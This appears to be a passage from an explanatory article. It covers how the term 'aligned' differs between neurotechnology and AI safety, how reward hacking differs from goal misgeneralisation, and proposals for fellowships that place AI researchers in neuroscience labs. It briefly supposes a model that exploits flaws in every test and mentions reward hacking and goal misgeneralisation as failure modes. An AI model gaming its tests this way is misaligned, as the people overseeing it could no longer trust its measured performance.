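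Shared terms can also cause confusion. A neurotechnology funder may call a model "brain-aligned" if its internal activity resembles brain recordings, whereas in AI safety an aligned model does what people intend. A model could closely match brain recordings and still exploit flaws in every test. Even within machine learning, Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, although goal misgeneralisation can occur when the reward is entirely correct. A neurologist looking for an equivalent in the brain would need to know which of the two a colleague meant, because a patient with a distorted reward signal may need different treatment from one who learned the wrong lesson from a sound signal.

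Zador and colleagues blame part of this on training, since few AI researchers study neuroscience and few neuroscientists can write their findings as algorithms. They recommend fellowships that place AI researchers in neuroscience laboratories for one to three years, compared with one year for the grants at Stanford. They would send the fellows in groups, because people sent alone to an unfamiliar department rarely do well there.
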